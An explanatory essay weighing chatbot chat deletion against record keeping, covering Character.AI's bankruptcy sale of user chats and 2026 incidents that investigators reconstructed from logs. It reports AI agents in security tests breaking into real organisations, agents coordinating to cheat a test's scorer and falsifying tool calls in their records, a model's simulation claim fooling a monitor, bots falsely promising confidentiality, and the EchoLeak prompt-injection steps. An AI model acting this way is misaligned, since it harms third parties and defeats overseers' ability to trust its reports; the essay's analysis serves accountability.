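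Experiments give better evidence on that question. *Temporary sharing prompts unrestrained disclosures that leave lasting negative impressions* (Hofstetter, Rüppell and John, 2017) compared temporary with permanent sharing in nine studies, conducted online and on college campuses. According to Harvard University's summary, *Harvard researcher shows peril of social posts* (2017), people were more likely to post something uninhibited when they expected it to disappear, but viewers judged them just as harshly. Hofstetter explains in USI's *Selfies are forever* that viewers care about what somebody shares and pay little attention to how they share it. Deleting the picture doesn't undo the opinion a viewer has already formed.

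Unlike such a viewer, a language model carries nothing over from one chat to the next unless the product stores something for it, so the woman doesn't need to worry that it will think less of her next week. But a company can keep a conclusion about a user after deleting the text it was based on. Character.AI, a service on which people talk with AI characters, gave risk scores to users it had flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Such a score, or a saved memory in ChatGPT, is the closest equivalent to the viewer's lasting impression.

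It is harder to predict whether a promise of deletion leads people to confide more in a chatbot. Some already confide in chatbots because they expect no judgement, and the promise may change little for them. Others worry more about the company than about the chatbot, and they might type things into a disappearing chat that they would otherwise keep to themselves.

An older experiment, summarised by the research archive CPS-VO, suggests that the apparent audience affects what people disclose. Participants described sources of stress to one of three automated agents. The agent with a human-like persona was twice as likely as the others to receive answers with very little detail. But participants also told it about more money worries and more long-lasting problems, so they were not simply more guarded with it. The experiment did not test promises of deletion. A direct test would give people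 the same assistant, tell a randomly chosen half that the chat will vanish, and compare what they type.

Even if deletion makes people less careful, the harm depends on who reads the chat. In the example of the single theft, a 30-day window cuts three years of chats to one month. The thief would get more than under permanent storage only if the woman wrote more than 36 times as much sensitive material. But a company that can read chats as they arrive doesn't need an archive. The window doesn't protect her from that company during the first month, and anything extra she confides exposes her further. So a temporary chat is most likely to backfire when the reader is the company that offers it.

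### What "private" seems to promise

Web browsers had this problem long before chatbots. A private browsing window deletes its history and cookies from the computer when the user closes it, which helps hide the user's activity from the next person to use that computer. Websites can still record the visit, and an employer's network or an internet provider may see which sites the user opened. It is a mistake to think "private" means hidden from all of them. A temporary chat invites much the same mistake, because "temporary" describes how long the record lasts, not who can read it in the meantime.

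Chatbots add a new source of confusion, because users can ask them about privacy and get a confident answer. Character.AI's chatbot told users who asked that their conversations were confidential and that it would share nothing without their permission. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a court filing that quoted these assurances, made by the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts tests by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI bot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me".

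A model can produce such a sentence without any information about the company's servers. The bot was playing a therapist, and a therapist would say something like this. But a user has little reason to suspect that the assistant's statements about its own product are unreliable.

The law also does not protect these conversations as it does sessions with a therapist. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Privacy Is an Oxymoron* (2025) observes that people confide in chatbots as though legal privacy rights applied. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has confirmed that the company must hand over conversations when subpoenaed, though he thinks they should be protected like a therapist's notes.

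### What the companies' policies allow

How much a user gains from deletion also depends on what would otherwise happen to the chat. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, which King, Klyman and colleagues presented at the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, is the most detailed comparison. It covers 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, for the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The team sorted the provisions by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second member checked each person's work.

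King and colleagues concluded that all six companies train their models on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Anthropic had been the exception until it announced in August 2025 that it would start using chats unless users opted out. Business customers' data was generally exempt, but ordinary users had to find the opt-out setting themselves, where one existed.

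The study's overview lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as not doing so. But its main text concludes that all six appear to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Both can be true if the overview describes ordinary chats and the main text includes the exceptions.

The exceptions can be large. Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but if human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for three years, separated from the user's account. Anthropic kept chats for five years unless the user had opted out of training, in which case it kept them for 30 days.

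Separating a chat from an account doesn't make it anonymous. King and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions being HIV-positive and, while asking for advice, reveals how they caught the virus. A reader learns far more from that explanation than from the diagnosis, and the explanation is still there after the person's name is removed. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received.

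Privacy policies are limited evidence because they set out what a company allows itself to do, not how many chats it has trained on or how often a reviewer opens one. Several of these policies have probably changed since. Still, someone deciding whether to type a sentence into a chatbot has to consider what the company may do with it later, and most of these policies allowed the company to do a lot.

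### Shared chats in search results

In 2025, some ChatGPT conversations turned up in search results. King and colleagues report that when users shared a chat, OpenAI posted it on the web in a form that search engines could index. OpenAI removed the feature after public criticism. The researchers found that Amazon also posted shared Nova chats for indexing, with the user's name removed.

As with the Meta AI app, the exposure began when users shared something, not with a break-in. But sending a link to a sister is very different from publishing a page that strangers can find by searching for a drug's name. Automatic deletion would have prevented the exposure only if it also removed the shared page before search engines copied it.

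### The sale of Character.AI's chats

The company holding users' chats may change hands, a risk that users rarely think about and that Character.AI's bankruptcy illustrates most clearly. People talked with its characters for weeks or months, and it stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The US Trustee's filing put its audience at 12 million monthly active users, who typically spent two hours a day on the service. At least seven families had sued over suicides or mental harm that they blamed on its chatbots. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

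It then offered nearly everything it owned for sale, including the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. Minors had registered over 2.1 million of those accounts. In some chats, AI characters had drawn children and adults into explicit sexual conversations. In others, users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile, internet address and any risk score.

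Character.AI's privacy policy had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also let the company transfer that information if somebody bought the business. The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer. Even a careful reader could have misunderstood it, and most users had probably relied on what the characters told them.

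On 14 November, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for its app and chats. The bidder had existed for one day. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract that the two companies signed two days later. It had four main consequences for users:

- The sale depended on a court order that let the chats move without anyone's further consent.
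- The order also had to free the buyer from liability for users' conversations before the sale.
- Character.AI gave the buyer assurances about users' consent and its age checks, but these lapsed once the sale closed.
- The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period afterwards.

On 23 November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed sale (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They argued that the buyer could ignore requests to delete data, use the chats for any purpose, and resell them without telling users or the court. They asked the court to reject the terms and the bidder, and to deny the bidder a $350,000 fee if another buyer won. They argued that any sale should exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, and include conditions to protect everyone else.

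Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, had told Smalley in October that a buyer would be bound by the old privacy policy unless users agreed to a change. The attorneys general were more pessimistic after the contract appeared. Their view seems safer because the contract called for protections for the buyer but none for users. Much would depend on the terms of the judge's order.

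The auction continued despite the objection. Character.AI revealed that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was backing the bidder, and the judge approved the bid as the lead bid on 24 November, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026). However, the court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

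Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app and business at the start of December. It offered $24.7 million in cash, and other benefits brought the total to over $32 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It would get the website and apps, the brand, the AI models, and the accounts and chats. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without the chat histories. We can't tell what the chats were worth because the app's price covers a whole business, but Disney's bid shows that a buyer would pay a similar sum for other parts of the company.

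Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts and histories, but that no under-18 accounts or their data would transfer. The sale still needed the judge's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month.

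Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, at least for children who gave their real age. A 15-year-old who signed up as an adult could still be in the archive. For adults, the announcement includes the buyer's commitment to "high safety and privacy standards", which is much weaker than a condition in a court order.

If Character.AI had deleted chats after 30 days, the buyer would have received about a month of conversations instead of years. The profiles and risk scores would have remained unless the company had deleted those too. Deletion would have protected users better than any promise about future use, because a new owner can break a promise or never make it. But the company's explanation for moving the chats is also true, though incomplete. Many users presumably want to keep them.

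### What users give up

*Snapchat, Ephemerality, and Loss* (2017) draws on interviews with 15 Snapchat users. They wanted their messages to vanish, but later wanted some of the lost pictures back. Some conversations also lost their meaning and context because they depended on content that was gone. Users developed workarounds, such as acting before the content vanished or working with others to save it. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these losses are.

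When a chat with an AI disappears, the user can't ask a friend on the other end whether they kept a copy. If the woman takes screenshots, her phone may upload them to a photo service, which would then have a record of her symptoms even though the AI provider has none. An export button that saved the chat to a locked file would serve her better than leaving her to find her own way to keep it.

Losing past chats matters more the longer a problem lasts. Someone asking how long to boil an egg loses nothing when the chat disappears. But the woman may ask about her dizziness for months, as her doctor changes the dose and she tries to work out which tablet caused what. Each time she starts again, she may leave out an important detail. Forgetting every conversation would also make a companion character on Character.AI a very different product.

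She also can't check what the assistant told her before. Suppose it says in March that she may take the tablet at any time of day, and in June that she may take it only in the morning. If she had both chats, she could see that the answers conflict, or that she had asked about two different tablets. From memory alone, she can't tell whether the assistant changed its advice or she misread it the first time. A pharmacist trying to help her would also want the exact words.

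Losing a chat matters most when a chatbot has done serious harm. Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death* reports that Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son's suicide, and that their complaint quotes his conversations with ChatGPT. If those chats had vanished when he closed the app, his parents might never have learned what ChatGPT told him.

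A teenager in that position might well choose the disappearing mode, if it were available, so that his parents wouldn't see the chats. So might a teenager hiding from an abusive parent, whom the mode could really protect. The software can't reliably distinguish between the two. The choice is easier to defend for adults, because the person who gives up the record is usually the one who would have needed it. But the woman still has to decide before she knows whether the advice was any good.

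## What investigators lose when the records are gone

A company that sets a retention window has to guess which records will matter, like the woman choosing between a lasting chat and a disappearing one. Two connected investigations in the summer of 2026 show how much can depend on that guess.

### The search that found three intrusions

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked whether Claude had ever done something similar. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July the company began searching 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs in which Claude had broken into a total of three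 real organisations.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one exercise, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

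The earliest intrusions dated from April, at least 84 days before the search began. A 30-day limit would have deleted all records from before 23 June, including those of the April runs. Anthropic's July account doesn't date the other runs, so we can't tell how many of the six runs' records would have survived.

Some traces would have remained elsewhere, probably in the victims' server logs and perhaps in those of Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. But these would have helped only someone who already suspected Claude, and nobody did. Anthropic could have searched every transcript it still had and truthfully reported finding nothing from April.

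These records came from Anthropic's own tests, on machines with no access to customer data. Nobody had confided in Claude during the tests, and the only private information in the records was probably what Claude had taken from the victims. The case for keeping such records is therefore very strong, but it doesn't justify keeping the woman's questions about her dizziness. It is more relevant to the logs of customers' agents, because those agents can also harm people who don't know an agent was involved. The comparison is still imperfect, because for the tests Anthropic had switched off safeguards that it says would have blocked this behaviour in its public products.

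### Kept, but not read

The July search missed the fourth intrusion, which happened in January, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company noticed the transcripts only while gathering files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the intrusion in August, at least 182 days after it happened.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that almost no other developer could run a search on that scale.

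Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before July, the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. Anthropic therefore held the January transcript for about half a year without learning anything from it.

By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed a similar case within days. Agents in a security test had acted against real people and organisations, unsuccessfully as far as the institute knows. The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), dates the activity to 25–28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that on 28 July AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, which it traced to 10 of 122 test runs. A log kept for a week would therefore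 have been enough to start an investigation.

Anthropic was also able to correct its own account because it still had the old transcripts. In July, it had said that Claude attacked real targets because the model believed they were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought this explanation was too generous. Researchers had edited the evidence in the old transcript and restarted Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards carrying on.

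This kind of experiment requires the same version of the model and the full transcript, because the researchers have to give the model everything it had read up to that moment. They could have learned from an action log that Claude published the package, but they couldn't have used the log to test Claude's explanation.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face investigated the attack as its victim. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of roughly one every 22 seconds.

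Most of the evidence came from a computer that belonged to neither company. The attackers had first taken over a code sandbox, an isolated space for running programs, that a cloud provider's customer had left open to the public, and they used it as a base. While Hugging Face was stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agent's logs from that sandbox and matched them with its own platform's logs. If someone had wiped the sandbox first, Hugging Face would have had only its own logs.

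The volume of evidence was itself a problem. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI agents to sort the logs in hours, a job that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers.

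Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but together they led the agent to a route that worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, noticed that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud service included the setting "DryRun=True", which simulates an action without carrying it out. If the log had listed the commands without their settings, the agent would have seemed to be trying to wreck the system.

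When Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, it had more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies made the connection. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems led its staff to look into a security test. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

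OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker from a few credentials, an account name and a server name. They needed records from both companies to do this, but not the agents' reasoning. If OpenAI had deleted its records, Hugging Face could still have followed up the server name, but OpenAI would have found it much harder to confirm what its agents had done.

The activity began long before the attack. OpenAI traces it to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. On 12 May, an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, and by 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. If OpenAI had deleted all the relevant records after 30 days, the records of these early events would have been gone by 20 July.

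OpenAI did preserve some evidence before it knew how important it was. After heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable, responders took the damaged system offline on 5 July and saved its storage. But an alert on 27 June had already led staff to discover that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the staff on call had advised that the test didn't need to stop.

### What the agents' transcripts added

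OpenAI later let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, examine the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning and on the contents of the message board.

Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents had taken part, coordinating through the message board. Hugging Face had inferred that the agent wanted to steal the answers to its test, but the transcripts suggested to Wijk and colleagues that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so they could make cheating look legitimate. Many of the agents believed their tasks were impossible.

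OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing those tasks might have stopped the attack, while hiding the answers better might not have. Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from its own logs.

Even this unusually rich collection had gaps. Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and none included the time of each action, so the researchers had to estimate the times. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified tool calls in their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were all in small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

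The researchers used about $400,000 worth of model time over six days to read the text, because people couldn't have read so much in that time. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and it made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time.

### How long is long enough?

A record survives until an event is discovered if the retention window is at least as long as the delay before discovery. For Anthropic's April intrusions, that delay was at least 84 days. A 90-day window would have preserved the records only if the intrusions happened on or after 24 April. A 180-day window would have preserved them whatever the date in April, but the January transcript would have been deleted at least two days before discovery.

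A company choosing a window doesn't know D in advance, so it has to think about the probability that a record will survive. A simple model assumes that an undiscovered event has the same chance of coming to light every day. The delay then follows an exponential distribution, and if the average delay is *m* days:

probability that the record survives = 1 − e^(−T/m)

Suppose the average delay is 45 days, an illustrative number that doesn't come from data on AI incidents. With a 30-day window, the record survives about 49% of the time (1 − e^(−30/45) ≈ 0.49).

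Harm that builds up gradually needs a longer window. If an attacker uses a stolen key for three weeks, the first day's record is already 21 days old when the attack ends. For harm that builds up over B days, the whole record survives only if B + D is at most T, with D now counted from the end of the build-up. The same 45-day average gives:

| Retention window | Single event | Harm over 21 days | Harm over 60 days |
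|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 49% | 18% | 0% |
| 90 days | 86% | 78% | 49% |
| 180 days | 98% | 97% | 93% |

Extending the retention window from 30 days to 90 provides most of the benefit for investigating a single event. If the harm builds up over two months, however, investigators have only about an even chance of getting the whole record with a 90-day window. The Hugging Face attack was closer to this second case, since the agents' first note dated from 12 May and the companies made the connection 69 days later. A partial record is still useful, because the last month may be enough to identify who was responsible.

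Ordinary computer intrusions are often discovered faster than the 45-day example assumes. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 11 days in the cases it investigated in 2024. When an outsider reported the intrusion, the median was 26 days. If delays followed the simple model, a 30-day window would preserve the record of a single event about 85% of the time with an 11-day median and 55% with a 26-day median.

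These figures are probably too optimistic for AI agents. They include only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, and many of the victims had security staff looking for intruders. The assumption of a constant daily chance of discovery doesn't fit Anthropic's case either. For months, there was almost no chance that anyone would notice the April intrusions, and then another company's announcement led Anthropic to find them within three days. Records have to last until something like that happens, and nobody can plan when it will.

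A company can also speed up detection instead of keeping records for longer. Only the ratio of T to *m* matters, so a company that cuts its average delay from 45 days to 15 gets the same 86% from a 30-day window that it would otherwise get from 90 days. Faster detection reduces users' privacy less than longer storage does if the monitoring software keeps little of what it reads.

Since the summer, Anthropic has built monitors that block an agent's actions during a test, and says they reliably catch behaviour like that in its four incidents. It also tried monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards, but these would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, because the model claimed it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that as true. If the record is gone, nobody can use a better monitor later to find what the first one missed.

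### The cockpit voice recorder

Airlines have dealt with a similar conflict for decades. A cockpit voice recorder runs throughout a flight and continually records over its oldest sound. Until recently, the recorders on most airliners kept the last two hours. Almost everything pilots say is erased by the end of the next flight unless something goes wrong. After an accident, the airline has to stop the recorder and preserve the recording.

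Investigators can lose a record because people recognise the problem too late to save it. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet nearly landed in San Francisco on a taxiway where four other airliners were waiting. It pulled up in time, and flew again the next morning before the airline's senior staff understood how close it had come. By then the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the pilots' conversation with the next crew's.

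Investigators can also lose records when the problem is obvious. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The plane landed safely, but nobody disconnected the cockpit recorder in time, and investigators lost the recording of the emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018. Congress made them mandatory for airliners in 2024 and gave airlines six years to refit existing planes. The change gives staff about a day longer to recognise a problem or remember to stop the recorder.

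The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, objected that longer recordings would intrude on its members' privacy and make leaks and misuse more likely. But US law bars the NTSB from publishing the audio, although it can release a written transcript of the relevant parts, and bars the aviation regulator from using a recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence. People whose chatbot conversations are on file have no comparable protection governing how others may use them.

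An airliner also carries a second recorder, which stores instrument readings such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls. Airliners were already keeping 25 hours of these readings when they kept only two hours of speech, so an investigator could learn what the plane did on an earlier flight without hearing what the pilots talked about.

An AI company could do the same by deleting agents' transcripts on a rolling schedule and stopping the deletion when something goes wrong. OpenAI did roughly this when it preserved the storage of its damaged software store. The difficult part is deciding what should trigger the stop. A crash is hard to miss, but if an agent pays the woman's clinic twice, she may not notice until her next bank statement. A provider could stop deletion after a security alert, a disputed payment or a user's complaint, and give users a button to stop it themselves.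 None of these measures would have saved Anthropic's April transcripts under a 30-day limit, because the company received no alert or complaint.

A button that stops deletion could also undermine everyone else's privacy. If the provider froze every record whenever any customer complained, little would ever be deleted. The stop should cover only the records of the affected task and anything closely connected to it.

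### When the evidence is a conversation

A chatbot conversation may itself have caused the harm. After Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, his parents searched his phone for an explanation, expecting to find it in his messages or search history. Instead they found months of conversations with ChatGPT. His father printed more than 3,000 pages of them.

The parents' complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court that August, describes a gradual change from homework help in the autumn to talk of suicide in the following months. It also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

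OpenAI used the same record in its defence. In its November 2025 reply, the company said that a full reading showed ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It argued that the complaint had quoted the chats selectively, and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. A court can compare the two accounts because the transcripts still exist. If only a few screenshots had survived, neither side could establish what came before or after them.

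The parents found the chats on a phone, but the app was displaying what was in the account, and the lasting copy was on OpenAI's servers. If a chat had vanished from both the phone and the servers, they would have been left with any screenshots he had taken, signs that he used the app, and whatever he had told other people.

If the chats had been deleted after 30 days, the parents could have found the final month by searching immediately, but not the earlier change that their complaint describes. They sued about four and a half months after their son's death, when the final month's chats would also have been gone unless somebody had already asked OpenAI to preserve them. The whole record they needed when they filed included conversations that were nearly a year old.

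The chats can establish what ChatGPT told him, but not whether he would have lived if it had answered differently. They also expose a dead teenager's most private thoughts to lawyers, reporters and strangers without his consent.

In another case, the victim had not taken part in the chats. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions, including his belief that she was plotting against him. Soelberg had posted videos of some of the chats online, but according to the complaint, OpenAI declined to give the estate the full history.

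Adams could not have saved a copy of those conversations, and her son had ample opportunity to delete them. If he had used a mode in which the provider kept nothing, the estate would have had only the parts he chose to publish. This is hard to fix because a provider can't know in advance which users will harm someone, so it would have to keep everyone's chats to be sure of having the ones investigators need.

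Each family can see only one set of chats, but a provider that keeps many can look for patterns. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A provider with a sealed system like Incognito Chat could have software count such conversations and release only the total. But once the chats were gone, nobody could read a sample to check whether the software had classified them correctly or to see how the assistant had replied.

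## Can an agent's actions be logged without keeping the conversation?

When someone has only talked to a chatbot, deleting the conversation deletes most of the evidence. An agent also takes actions, so the company running it could compromise by deleting the conversation and keeping a list of what the agent did. The woman's questions about her dizziness would be deleted, but she could still look up the cancelled appointment or the payment if something went wrong.

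Suppose the agent cancels Thursday's appointment, searches her email for the clinic's invoice, and pays it. Its action log might look like this (the details are invented):

| Time | Action | Target | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:58:40 | Cancel booking | Heart clinic, Thursday 9:30 | Patient's signed-in session | Cancelled |
| 14:01:12 | Search mailbox | "clinic invoice" | Patient's email account | Opened two emails |
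| 14:02:11 | Pay invoice | Clinic, invoice 5521, $60 | Patient's approval at 14:01:58 | Paid |

Now suppose that one of the two emails was a forgery. It claimed that the clinic had changed banks, so the agent sent the $60 to a thief. How much a reviewer could learn depends on what the company kept:

| | Full transcript | Actions only | Actions plus encrypted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Cancelled, searched and paid | The same | The same |
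| Who authorised it? | Her typed instructions and her approval | Her approval of the payment, but nothing for the cancellation | Her approval; her instructions once someone unlocks them |
| Why did the agent do it? | Usually clear from what it read and wrote | A guess | Usually clear, once unlocked |
| Did an outsider manipulate it? | The forged email is there | Perhaps a suspicion, if the log includes the account number | The forged email is there, once unlocked |
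| What would a thief learn from the records? | Her symptoms, her emails and the rest | The clinic, the appointment and the payment | The same as from actions only, without the keys |

In the last column, the company keeps the whole transcript but encrypts everything except the action entries, and someone releases the decryption key only for a review. The record is as informative as a full transcript until someone destroys the key, after which it is no more informative than an actions-only log. The company therefore still has to decide how long to keep the key.

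### What the missing text is worth

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how much harder it is to trace an agent's failures without its inputs. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the step at which each failure became unavoidable. An AI model given the complete record found that step in 30% of cases and named the responsible component in 66%. When it saw what the agents wrote without their inputs or a description of the system, the figures were 17% and 54%.

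An action log contains even less than those output-only records, so it would probably do no better. But the model usually failed to find the step even when given the full record, so keeping the conversation improves the chance of an explanation without guaranteeing one.

An action log can be much better at showing whether an action was authorised. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log refers to a permission from a separate authorisation server. The server's log shows that a person approved that recipient and that attachment a few seconds before the mail gateway delivered the email. For another email, the agent's log shows only that somebody clicked "confirm" in the chat window, and the server has no matching permission. The click doesn't prove that the person agreed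 to send that file to that address.

Checking the first email doesn't require the conversation or even the attachment, because the records identify the attachment by a digital fingerprint. Likewise, the woman's approval should cover the account number as well as the amount. If her screen showed only "Clinic, $60", her approval is not evidence that she agreed to pay the thief's account.

The cancellation is a harder case because she authorised it by typing a request, which is deleted with the conversation. The agent could ask her to confirm each cancellation and log her answer, though this would add a step for her. Even then, as Zhao acknowledges, no record can establish what a person understood when they approved something.

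### An attack in an email

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows most clearly what an actions-only log can miss. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public accounts:

1. An attacker emails an employee. The message reads like an ordinary business request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about an internal project. Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's own files.
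3. Following the instructions in the email, Copilot adds an image to its answer and puts confidential information in the image's web address.
4. The employee's app tries to load the image automatically. The request goes through a Microsoft Teams service that the app trusts, which passes the address, including the secret, to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to click anything. The email also included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer didn't show where the instructions came from.

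A log of Copilot's actions would show a routine search, some opened documents and an answer. It might not show the theft, because the employee's app sent the data when it loaded the image. The cause was in the text that Copilot read, which Ezell and colleagues would classify as a contextual factor. Reddy and Gujral therefore advise organisations to log prompts, sources and outgoing traffic, with privacy protections.

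If a log lists each email the agent read, without storing the text, investigators can look for the suspicious message in the employee's mailbox, provided nobody has deleted it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log that also stores a fingerprint of everything the agent retrieved. Investigators who find a copy can then confirm that it is exactly what the agent read. Finding a copy is harder for a web page than for an email, because an attacker who controls the page can change it after the attack.

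The timeline of EchoLeak is another reason to keep references for longer than text. The security firm Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. A customer checking that claim on 11 June would have found little in a 30-day store of transcripts, which would have reached back only to 12 May. A 180-day log, now the default for Copilot, would have reached back to mid-December and listed the emails Copilot consulted while the flaw was open.

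### When the entry is the secret

An action log can also reveal too much. Someone who reads "cancelled oncology appointment" can guess that the user may have cancer, even without the conversation.

Even a sparse record can be revealing when an agent takes many steps. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that visit 70 to 140 web domains to research a question. Their attack used only what an eavesdropper such as an internet provider can see, which is the addresses an agent contacts and when. It recovered over 73% of the functional and subject knowledge in users' prompts, by their own measure of similarity, and inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits over several sessions. The woman's agent visits far fewer sites, but an action log normally contains more detail than an eavesdropper can see.

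The company could move the clinic's name into the encrypted part of the record and leave "cancelled a booking" in the open log. That would hide her illness from an administrator who browses the log, but an auditor couldn't spot, say, an agent that keeps cancelling appointments at the same clinic unless someone unlocked the entries first. Hiding the account number in the payment entry would do more harm, because that number is the best clue to the forged email.

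### A log that can forget

Investigators want a log that nobody can secretly alter, while users want to be able to delete what it contains about them. A company can partly satisfy both by encrypting each record with a separate key, linking the encrypted records in a chain, and later destroying a record's key instead of the record.

The chain uses a hash function, H, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly match with a different input. If c(i) is the encrypted version of record number i, its fingerprint is:

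h(i) = H(h(i−1), c(i))

Each fingerprint therefore depends on the current record and, through the previous fingerprint, on every record before it.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256. A toy version makes the arithmetic visible. Let H multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the encrypted record, and keep the last two digits, starting from 10. This would be useless for security, since anyone could find other records with the same fingerprint, but the links work the same way:

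| Record | Content before encryption | Encrypted record c(i) | Calculation | Fingerprint h(i) |
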